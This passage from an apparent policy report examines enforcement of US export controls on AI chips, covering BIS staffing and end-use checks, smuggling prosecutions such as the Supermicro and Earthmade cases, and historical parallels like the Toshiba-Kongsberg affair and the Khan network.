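The likelihood of a penalty matters more than its size. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the goods. For a server maker that earns 10% on a sale, the expected fine exceeds the profit once the chance of a maximum fine is above 5%. For a chip designer that earns 70%, the chance must be above 35%. Both figures leave out legal costs and the possibility of an export ban, which would hurt far more than a fine. As of early December 2026, American authorities had charged neither Nvidia nor Supermicro over diverted AI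 servers, so companies have had little reason to think a fine is likely and have less to fear than the salespeople on trial.

Shortages make it less likely that Nvidia tolerates diversion for the money, because while customers are waiting for chips, it can sell a refused order to someone else and lose almost nothing. Nvidia told reporters in October 2026 that the diversion that authorities had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. If Nvidia believes this, it may have seen little need to spend effort on the problem.

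Supermicro was in a different position, because server makers compete to sell machines built around the same chips. Company-1 was at one point Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer, according to the indictment. Supermicro's compliance staff paused shipments twice, but deliveries resumed both times. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the review by Supermicro's audit committee was open-ended and that the company would reassess its reliance on a few customers in Southeast Asia. In August, Supermicro said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, a statement that does not cover former leaders.

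Nvidia could pressure server makers by withholding chips. Warren pointed out that Nvidia still listed Supermicro as a partner in June, less than three months after the indictment, and that Supermicro had told investors in May that it was expanding the partnership. Nvidia could make future allocations depend on how well a server maker checks its buyers, which would be less harsh than dropping a company that prosecutors have not accused.

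The H200 licences for China depend on sellers checking who will use the chips. A letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, argues that if Nvidia failed to notice buyers in Southeast Asia diverting servers, it is unlikely to control what happens to chips it ships directly to China. American laboratories can test the chips before they leave, but cannot see who uses them afterwards. For sales to countries that the November 2026 rule left out, such as Taiwan and India, the seller's own questions are often the only American check before export.

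## The Bureau of Industry and Security: staff, budget and inspections

When sellers ask too few questions, BIS has to find the diverted chips itself. In November 2026 it had fewer than 200 special agents to investigate violations, and they also pursue people who smuggle aircraft parts, firearms, toxic chemicals and machine tools. The staffing figure comes from RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on a partisan conservative site that draws on reporting by The Atlantic.

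### How BIS finds evasion

Export compliance specialists at BIS search licence applications, shipping records and intelligence reports for questionable sales. Other offices give them the names of suspect companies, and insiders send tips. Several members of Congress stressed the importance of whistleblowers at a hearing in July 2026, according to Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). If a suspicious shipment has not yet left, officers can detain it while they investigate, or seize it. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* lists 705 detentions and 232 seizures across all kinds of goods in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

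This system works best for goods that leave from an American port, where the exporter normally files a declaration. Exporters file no such declaration for a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, and until November 2026 they usually didn't have to apply for a licence either. An official described a system that would help BIS screen all of the roughly 40,000 licence applications it received each year instead of about 800, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New era for export enforcement likely to endure, official says*. Screening applications cannot flag sales for which nobody applied for a licence.

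This can cause delays. In the Megaspeed inquiry, Commerce did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until the month Megaspeed's buying rush ended. CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS whenever they re-export controlled chips or transfer ownership of them, which would give the agency such records without a request.

BIS agents can investigate crimes, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The FBI and Homeland Security, which includes the customs officers at American ports, also investigate export crimes. These agencies work together in the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which Defense Department investigators joined in 2023, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Export Control Crackdown* (2025). BIS co-led the investigation behind the Supermicro indictment, while the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed inquiry. BIS keeps the civil tools, including fines and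 the Entity List.

### Budget and staff

BIS has grown, but much more slowly than the trade it regulates. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department plan its workforce for the long term, and the department agreed.

The table shows the years since then. For the whole agency, the 2025 total and the 2026 request come from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), and the later totals come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement figures come from testimony to Congress by David Peters, who runs export enforcement, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. Peters's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) covers 2025 and the 2026 request, and Kessler's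 *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) covers the rest.

| Fiscal year | Whole agency | Enforcement unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, appropriated | $191 million | $87 million |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | about $194 million |
| 2026, appropriated | $235 million | $122 million |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million |

For 2026, Congress provided $44 million of the $112 million increase the administration wanted. In late November 2026, almost two months into the new fiscal year, lawmakers were still considering the request for 2027.

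All these sums are small compared with the chip trade. Malaysia alone imported $6.5 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, about 75 times what BIS had for enforcing every export control worldwide that year. CNAS estimated that smugglers netted $140 million from three reported deals, more than double an enforcement budget of $55 million. That budget figure is probably too low. It matches the $54.7 million for 2024 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), a figure that covers only the part of the unit's work that counts as defence-related. The profits were about 1.6 times the $87 million budget that Peters gives for 2025.

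The 2027 request would increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The licensing side of BIS would get 38 more positions, mostly for engineers and technical experts who help build enforcement cases. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that almost none of the increase would help exporters with licensing.

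BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), and RedState put the number of agents overseas in November 2026 at about a dozen. Either around half of the 25 funded overseas positions were empty, or the 25 include analysts and other staff.

### The officers abroad

Export control officers work from American embassies and consulates. Each covers a region, meets local companies and officials, and carries out end-use checks. During fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 officers and one analyst in ten places. New posts in Taiwan and Finland opened around that time. The analyst works in Canada. Two agents based in the United States travel to countries outside the officers' regions.

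BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from more than 1,400 in 60 countries the year before, according to the findings of a House bill on Congress.wiki. The 11 officers abroad did about 88% of the 2025 checks, or about 147 each. That is about three a week, in addition to their other duties. There are ten posts for the 73 countries, or about seven countries per post.

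The annual report does not separate AI chips from other goods. At $250,000 a server, Malaysia's imports over those four months in 2025 would come to about 26,000 machines, 14 times the number of checks BIS made that year on all goods worldwide. One check can cover hundreds of servers, so a small team could still visit the largest buyers. But it would need to know which buyers to visit, and to visit them more than once, because a server can be moved the week after a check.

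### One end-use check

A pre-licence check takes place before BIS decides on an application, and a post-shipment verification takes place after delivery. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in 2025 were pre-licence checks. Most AI servers sold to Southeast Asia needed no licence at the time, so their buyers would not have faced a pre-licence check. The November 2026 rule gives BIS more opportunities to inspect a site before chips arrive.

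The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check proceeds:

1. A specialist in the United States chooses a sale and asks the exporter for papers, such as the licence, the invoice, the airway bill and a description or photograph of the goods.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The officer arranges the visit through the American embassy.
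3. The officer goes to the site, checks that the company can account for the goods and is using them as declared, and collects evidence.
4. The officer recommends a rating. "Favorable" means that the company is following the rules, "unfavorable" means that there are signs of misuse or diversion, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check. A supervisor makes the final decision.
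5. After an unfavorable rating, the specialist opens an investigative lead. Either bad rating should put the company on an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of later licence applications.

American officials have no power to enter a foreign warehouse, so a check depends on the customer's consent and often on the host government's. BIS can penalize refusal by putting a company on its public Unverified List, which subjects it to stricter rules for receiving American goods. It may list a company if it cannot confirm that the company is genuine, even when the company's own government prevented the visit, as JD Supra explains. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* adds that a failed check may leave the exporter unable to ship.

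### How a check can fail

Because inspections require consent, a dishonest customer knows the inspectors are coming. In the Supermicro case, this allegedly left time to prepare the replica servers.

Auditors from the Inspector General's office found several failures in the checks that BIS made in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 to catch goods on their way to Russia and Belarus. The goods were not AI servers, but the specialists used the same software and guidance for other goods.

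The first problem was choosing which sales to check. Eight specialists made the selections, and most of those the auditors interviewed did not know about the agency's guide to priorities or did not use it. One looked at sales from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. The difference matters for AI chips because a smuggler can empty a warehouse within days and a five-year-old chip has lost most of its value.

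The agency also kept poor records. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked shipping documents or other evidence in the agency's main system. When asked, specialists found documents for 79 of these, but for seven checks they could not find even the officer's trip report. Supervisors sometimes set the final rating without seeing the photographs or emails the officer had collected.

Follow-up was slow or missing:

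- Specialists opened no lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks.
- They left 15 of the 94 companies with unverified checks off the watch list, and added 19 others only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days.
- They put none of the 29 unverified companies from 2022 on the public Unverified List. In one check, a supposed Hong Kong recipient had no office there and did not reply to BIS. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

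BIS told the auditors that almost 20% of the 676 Russia-related checks had ended badly, which in its view showed that the checks worked. The figure is correct, but officers could not complete 94 of those 132 checks. They found signs of misuse in the other 38, or about 6% of all the checks. An incomplete check is still a useful warning if someone acts on it.

### Old software, departures and delays

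Specialists search millions of shipping records by hand and track the results in spreadsheets. They record checks in a system that BIS designed for managing investigations. The system cannot merge data from different sources or suggest which shipments to inspect, so they copy the details in manually. In 2020, the Inspector General had already found that selection methods were inconsistent. BIS replied in March 2026 that it was working on automated tools and would introduce them as money became available. It accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations but refused to set a suitable number of high-risk checks, saying a target might make officers rush.

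Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees, including experts on semiconductors and enforcement, had left over the previous 18 months, according to RedState. If all of them worked at BIS, that would be about one in twelve of its funded positions in 2024. Commerce did not respond to CBS about these claims, but it has said elsewhere that it increased the number of agents, without giving figures.

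The Atlantic reported in November 2026 that Commerce had also assigned BIS agents to the personal security detail of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Two former officials said three or four agents usually served on it at a time. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited an exceptionally high number of credible threats against Lutnick. Four agents are about 2% of the bureau's agents, and nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a chip case.

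Licensing delays are harder to judge. BIS took 62 days on average to process a licence in 2025, against 60 the year before, despite a 43-day government shutdown. But it processed only about 30,500 applications, compared with over 45,000 in 2024 by the House bill's count. An average for finished applications can stay low while others wait. Members of the House committee complained about delays in July 2026, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) notes that Commerce has been engaging less with industry.

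Kessler's leadership is also in dispute. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, people familiar with the agency described mismanagement and secrecy about policy decisions, and said that staff had trouble working with other departments and with companies. They also said he had wanted to invite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to speak at the agency's annual conference. A BIS spokesperson replied that the agency had not yet invited any speakers.

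### Money, law, access or political will

Kessler blames funding. He told Congress that his staff were "overburdened", with more cases than they could handle. Lutnick argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters's figures partly support this. In fiscal year 2025, enforcement brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, more than three times its funding. But a few large cases can produce most of such a total, so each extra agent may not bring in as much.

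Peters also blames the law, which caps fines at twice a deal's value or about $374,000, whichever is greater, while the rules on arms exports allow about $1.2 million for each violation. This argument is weak for large chip deals, because a seller of three servers at $250,000 each already faces a fine of up to $1.5 million. Higher penalties would matter more for small shipments of spare parts or single cards.

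BIS told the auditors that it could not set the number of checks in advance, partly because they depend on access abroad. Access does limit checks where a government blocks visits, but it was not the main obstacle in the largest Southeast Asian cases, because inspectors visited both Megaspeed and Company-1's supposed stock.

The Inspector General faults BIS's management. The auditors accepted that resources were short but concluded that the shortage made a sound method for choosing targets more important. Written procedures cost little, and BIS had agreed to produce them after the 2020 audit.

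Former Commerce officials blame a lack of political will. One told CBS News, in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, but that "nothing happened". BIS added no companies to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and 23 November 2026, the first gap of more than a year since 2008. Legis1 reports that critics in both parties saw the freeze as a concession to trade diplomacy with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that his department and three other agencies supported listing Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen".

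Commerce answers such criticism by pointing to results. In November 2026 it claimed that penalties had risen 18-fold under the current administration, Business Today reported. A rise in fines does not show how many diverted chips BIS finds or how quickly it acts on its officers' reports.

A shortage of money explains the small number of officers and part of the poor follow-up, but it poorly explains the 13-month halt in new listings. Adding a company takes evidence and a published rule but not hundreds of new agents. A pending criminal investigation might be a reason to delay one listing, such as Megaspeed's, but hardly all of them. BIS added seven companies within weeks of Huang's resignation, before Congress had approved any of the extra money for 2027. On 20 November, three days before those additions, Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

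## Criminal prosecutions and civil penalties in the United States

The Justice Department can seek prison terms for smugglers in federal court, and BIS can fine exporters or bar them from trading. Adding a company to the Entity List limits what it can buy from then on but does not punish anyone for chips already in China.

### What prosecutors charge and must prove

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorises the EAR, makes it a crime to wilfully export controlled goods without a required licence, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Prosecutors usually add other charges, each with its own maximum sentence.

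| Charge | What it covers in chip cases | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Violating ECRA | Exporting chips without a required licence, or conspiring to | 20 years |
| Money laundering | Moving money to promote or hide the crime | 20 years |
| Smuggling | Sending goods out of the country contrary to any American law | 10 years |
| False statements | Lying to a federal officer, for example during an end-use check | 5 years |

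A court can also fine an individual up to $1 million under ECRA. Prosecutors can charge conspiracy even when no chips moved, because the charge punishes the agreement. In March 2026 they charged three people over the failed server orders for Thai companies, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

A defendant acts wilfully only if he knew that his conduct was unlawful, though he need not have known which regulation it broke. This is a stricter standard than "knowledge" under the EAR. A salesman who suspected that his servers were going to Shenzhen and chose not to ask has probably broken the EAR, but a jury might not find that he did so wilfully.

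Prosecutors look for concealment as evidence of intent, because a person who thinks a shipment is lawful has little reason to hide it. Invented labels and false customs descriptions help to prove both the export and the intent behind it. Private messages can be even stronger evidence. When agents searched the office of ALX Solutions, a small California exporter, they seized phones with messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade American law, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

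### Fines, denial orders and settlements

BIS needs less proof for a civil penalty than prosecutors need for a conviction. It has to show only that a violation probably occurred, and for many violations it doesn't have to show that the exporter knew about it. Not having to prove knowledge helps BIS most when goods went straight to a restricted buyer, because for a sale to a permitted country it still has to show what the seller knew.

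Most civil cases end in a settlement. BIS sends the company draft charges and the two sides negotiate. By settling, the company avoids a hearing before an administrative judge, and BIS gets a penalty sooner, often with an admission. Applied Materials, for example, paid $252.5 million to settle a case over its sales to the chipmaker SMIC, without a criminal conviction.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in transactions involving goods subject to the EAR and forbids others to supply that party with such goods. It can issue a temporary order without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation, and can deny export privileges for up to ten years after a criminal conviction. A denial order could put a server maker that depends on American chips out of business. BIS often suspends denial orders as part of a settlement, so that they take effect only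 if the company violates the settlement terms.

### The AI chip cases

The government has publicised six criminal investigations of AI chip smuggling since January 2025. The claims against anyone who has not pleaded guilty are allegations.

| Charges public | Defendants | Chips and value | Alleged route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, of ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | California to Singapore or Malaysia, then China | Charged; a prison sentence of June 2026 probably belongs to this case |
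| November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen (the Janford Realtor case) | 400 A100s exported and 50 H200s stopped; $3.89 million received | Through Malaysia and Thailand to China | Charged, November 2025 |
| December 2025 | Alan Hsu and Hao Global; Fanyue Gong; Benlin Yuan | H100s and H200s; $160 million exported or attempted | United States to Singapore, Hong Kong and China | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty by March 2026 |
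| March 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun (the Supermicro case) | Servers worth $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million itemised as diverted | Taiwan to Southeast Asia, then China | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
| March 2026 | Two US citizens and a Hong Kong national | At least 1,100 servers ordered; both sales fell through | California to Thailand, then China | Charged, March 2026 |
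| October 2026 | Greg Lui, of Earthmade Computer | Servers with A100s and H100s; over $300 million | Los Angeles to Malaysia or Singapore, then China | Arrested and charged, 1 October 2026 |

#### Hao Global

Alan Hsu and the dormant Texas company he used to buy chips pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. The court kept the case sealed until 8 December, and agents arrested Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December. Prosecutors called it the first case of its kind, according to KEDT.

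Hsu admitted smuggling and an offence concerning export information, apparently the false shipping papers. Dennis (2026) reports in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that some of these papers described the chips as "adapter modules". Hsu faces at most 10 years in prison because he did not plead to an ECRA charge. Yuan, who allegedly helped organise inspections of relabelled chips, is charged under ECRA and faces up to 20. Hsu was to be sentenced on 18 February 2026, but the outcome is unclear. Gong and Yuan were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in March, according to The Wire China.

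The government seized more than $50 million of Nvidia products and cash in the wider operation, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That is about the value of Hsu's chips that reached China. A smuggler who resells chips at twice the purchase price breaks even if he loses half of them, before paying brokers and carriers. At 1.5 times the purchase price, he breaks even if he loses a third. A seizure on this scale could therefore wipe out a network's profit, but agents have to find the goods before they leave the country.

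Prosecutors also allege that Yuan discussed a false story his company could tell the authorities to get the detained chips released.

#### ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor

Geng and Yang founded ALX Solutions shortly after the October 2022 controls took effect. The complaint describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received no payments from those companies but received money from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Such a mismatch between declared customers and payers is a warning sign that investigators can find in bank records without tracing the chips. Epoch AI counts about 1,600 H100s in the case.

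Janford Realtor was a Florida company with the name of a real-estate business. Its alleged customers in China paid $3.89 million by wire transfer, just under $10,000 for each of the 400 A100s that got through. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* describes Raymond, who founded an AI hardware distributor in Alabama, as the leader. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies two of the defendants as US citizens and two as Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, so the Tom's Hardware headline is wrong to call all four Americans.

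#### Greg Lui and Earthmade Computer

Lui, 38, owns Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him in late September 2026 for conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because he might flee.

Prosecutors allege that Lui told American manufacturers his servers were for users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send them on to China. One purchase order covered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), a packing list showed the servers leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

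The email would be good evidence of where the servers went, but prosecutors must also prove that Lui knew where they were going. His paperwork was more consistent than ALX's. In 2024 Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, so a bank would have seen payments coming from the goods' declared destination. But the customers' line of business was odd, because shipping companies normally carry servers for other people and have little use for hundreds of their own.

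At $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 H100s if they were all like those 27. Only three cases on the list Epoch AI published in April 2026 are larger. Lui's case was not on the list, although most of the alleged shipments were made in 2023 and 2024, so even a very large scheme can stay out of public view for two years.

The buyers' identity is uncertain. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, a Bloomberg report, mentions only buyers in China. Most of the known trade in smuggled chips runs through private dealers, so the official's claim needs more support than a quotation in a press release.

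### Seventeen defendants and an 18-fold rise

In its November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, the government said it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over billions of dollars of smuggled semiconductors, Business Today reports. That number seems accurate, since the six cases in the table include 16 people and Hsu's company, Hao Global. However, it counts all defendants charged, and only Hsu, Hao Global and Sun are publicly known to have pleaded guilty. Dennis counts eleven people because he leaves out the company and the ALX and Thai cases.

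The claim of "billions" depends on the Supermicro case. The six cases total about $2.9 billion if all of Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases went to China. The total falls to roughly $900 million if it includes only the $510 million that prosecutors have itemised in the Supermicro case and only those of Hsu's chips that arrived. The larger figure may be closer to the truth, since prosecutors say Company-1 diverted most of its servers, but they have not yet proved this.

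The government also said that monetary penalties had risen 18-fold compared with those under the Biden administration. The figure covers all export-control cases, including those involving aircraft parts and chipmaking machines, so it is weak evidence about AI chip cases. Business Today's account does not give the base for the comparison. It is unlikely to be total penalties under Biden, which included a $300 million settlement with Seagate in 2023, larger than any penalty since. Eighteen times that settlement alone would be $5.4 billion, and BIS has announced nothing close to this.

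The Applied Materials penalty alone could explain the whole rise only if the starting figure were $14 million. Adding the $278 million that enforcement brought in during fiscal year 2025 would raise the implied starting figure to about $29 million, still less than a tenth of Seagate's payment. The government probably compared a period of high penalties with a period of low ones that excluded Seagate, or used an average that it did not explain. Either way, the result depends on a few large settlements, and the Applied Materials settlement concerned machines shipped in 2021 and 2022.

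### Sentences and delays

The total statutory maximum is a poor guide to punishment because it adds up the maximums for every count. Tom's Hardware reports that the Janford defendants face up to 200 years in prison in a case involving $3.89 million. Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China* lists three maximums for Lui that total 50 years, in a case involving an alleged $300 million.

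Actual prison terms are much shorter. On 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The district, charge and nationality fit the ALX case but do not establish which defendant was sentenced. Federal prisoners serving more than a year can earn time off for good behaviour, so the extra day could reduce the time served to about ten months.

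In an older case, Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer who conspired to export chips with military uses to China, received a harsher sentence of 63 months in 2021. His associate Kiet Mai, who pleaded guilty to smuggling, got 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice. Federal sentencing guidelines set a starting level for export offences that, unlike the level for fraud, does not rise with the value involved. Judges may consider the volume of trade, but a smuggler who moves $300 million of servers does not automatically face a longer term than one who moves $3 million.

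Smuggling is probably profitable for anyone who keeps the money, although Nvidia called it "a losing proposition" after Lui's arrest. The 1,600 H100s in the ALX case were worth about $40 million at Nvidia's price, so a resale markup of 50 to 100% would leave $20 million to $40 million for those involved to share. With that much to gain, ten months in prison is less of a deterrent than losing the chips or the proceeds.

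Punishment also comes late, as the known dates show.

| Case | Months from first known shipment or order to public charges | Months from last |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | 34 | 1 |
| Hao Global | 14 | 7 |
| Supermicro | 29 | 10 |
| Thai orders | 29 | 23 |
| Earthmade Computer | at least 33 | at least 21 |

The Supermicro figures run from the alleged start of the scheme and from the last shipments that prosecutors itemise. Investigators may have good reason to wait, since a longer investigation can expose more of a network. But the chips keep working in the meantime, and two years is a large part of an AI chip's useful life. Trials add further delay. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported in June that Liaw's trial had moved to March 2027, which confirms the later account of that date. By then, 22 months will have passed since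 the last itemised shipments.

### Who is out of reach

Of the 16 defendants, reports describe only Chang as a fugitive. He ran sales from Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. The number of fugitives is low mostly because of whom prosecutors choose to charge. Nearly all the defendants lived or worked in the United States, where agents could arrest them.

None of the known defendants is a buyer in China. Prosecutors say that Gong and Yuan conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, but they have not announced charges against those employees, Company-1's executives, or the Malaysian firms that allegedly sent Lui $176 million. Some of these people and firms may face sealed indictments.

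Extraditing the people abroad who finance smuggling would be difficult even after an indictment. China does not extradite its citizens, and the United States suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong in 2020. Treaties with other countries usually require that the conduct be a crime in both places, and breaking American export rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore. American prosecutors can therefore prosecute exporters and brokers in the United States, but the financiers can look for replacements.

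## Evasion of other controls: the Soviet bloc, nuclear networks and Russia since 2022

Western governments had trouble enforcing export controls against foreign buyers and middlemen long before the AI chip controls. They faced this problem first with the Soviet Union, then with a private network that sold nuclear equipment, and again with Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. These cases lasted long enough to show how buyers respond once governments start to catch their suppliers.

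### The Soviet Union and COCOM

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a small office in Paris. Its members, 15 countries by the 1980s, kept secret lists of embargoed goods, and a member needed the agreement of all the others to sell a listed item. No treaty bound them (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*), and COCOM could not punish a member that ignored the lists. Each country enforced the lists with its own customs officers and police. Goods also reached the Soviet bloc through Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which had not joined.

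The Soviet government organised its purchases centrally. Weapons ministries listed the Western equipment they wanted, and the KGB, military intelligence and the foreign trade ministry tried to get it. The West learned how well this worked from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He supplied 4,000 documents, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

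Weiss, who worked on the case on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in *The Farewell Dossier* that the KGB's technology collectors had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of their requests. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives a lower figure, about a third of more than 3,500 requests a year. The New York Times (1985) reported that the Defense Department's report was based largely on internal Soviet documents. Both figures can be right if unmet requests stayed on the list, because meeting a third of the remaining requests each year would satisfy about 70% of the original requests in three years.

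The Soviet Union also bought goods in bulk for its factories, and these purchases resemble the trade in AI chips more closely than the theft of blueprints does. The Defense Department identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that diverted goods, including brokers who took a percentage of the price. Over about a decade, these firms and other suppliers provided more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. Traders also shipped up to 100 million integrated circuits a year.

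The department concluded that these purchases had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. It was arguing for tighter controls at the time, so it had reason to stress Soviet gains. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that Soviet computing and microelectronics had trailed Western standards by 15 years. The gap may have widened again after 1985, since a country can run a factory with purchased machines without learning to design the next generation.

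Western governments used Vetrov's list of names to expel or compromise about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. The CIA also used his list of unmet requests to supply altered goods, including computer chips meant to fail later. Weiss judged the operation a great success, but he had proposed it himself. The collectors were vulnerable because a buyer who hides from the manufacturer cannot easily check that the goods are sound.

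#### The Toshiba and Kongsberg machines

The Soviet navy wanted quieter submarines, and a quiet propeller has complicated curves. Cutting those curves requires a milling machine that can control its movement along several axes at once. COCOM rules barred members from selling the Soviet Union machines that could control three or more axes at once.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company in which the electronics group Toshiba held 50.8%, agreed to sell four nine-axis machines to a Soviet trade organisation. They weighed about 220 tonnes each and cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a permitted two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad.

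Toshiba Machine fitted the machines with a two-axis control unit for the journey to make the false description look true. The Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) records that the defendants had planned from the start to replace the unit in the Soviet Union. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the real control computers, telling its own government that they were for simpler machines. Its employees converted the machines in Leningrad, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987. In 1984 Toshiba Machine shipped four five-axis machines, worth $10.7 million, as "drilling machines".

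Japan's licensing system relied on companies to fill in their applications truthfully, according to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. Wrubel reports that the trade ministry had 34 inspectors for COCOM rules. Nobody compared the cargo with the permit, so even a machine two storeys high drew no attention.

An insider probably exposed the scheme. Japanese officials said Kazuo Kumagai, the Moscow manager of the trading firm that arranged the deal, demanded money for his silence in December 1985 and then wrote to COCOM. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from clues. The court's findings support the Japanese account, because they include Kumagai's disclosure and describe how the participants then destroyed documents and agreed on a false report to the ministry. The public learned of the sale in April 1987, more than three years after the first machines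 started work.

By then the time limit for prosecuting the original sale had passed. Prosecutors could bring charges only over 12 cutter heads and some software, which the company had sent in 1984 after Soviet engineers complained about the machines. The court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about a twentieth of 1% of the value of the first four machines, and gave two employees suspended sentences. The trade ministry imposed a much heavier penalty, barring the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, over three times what it had charged for all eight machines.

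Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and planned to more than double its number of inspectors. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Estimates of the harm to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide to be useful. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* that American officials contradicted each other over whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

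### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, began buying parts in the 1970s for Pakistan's centrifuges, the spinning machines that concentrate uranium for a bomb. He later used the same suppliers to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which required around a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

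Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described how the network made some of them. In 2001 Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, allegedly ordered components from Scomi Precision Engineering, a workshop of about 30 people near Kuala Lumpur, and presented them as parts for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the work, took back each drawing when a part was finished and erased the files. Malaysia later detained Tahir for four years without trial, and a Swiss court convicted Tinner in 2012 over his role in the network.

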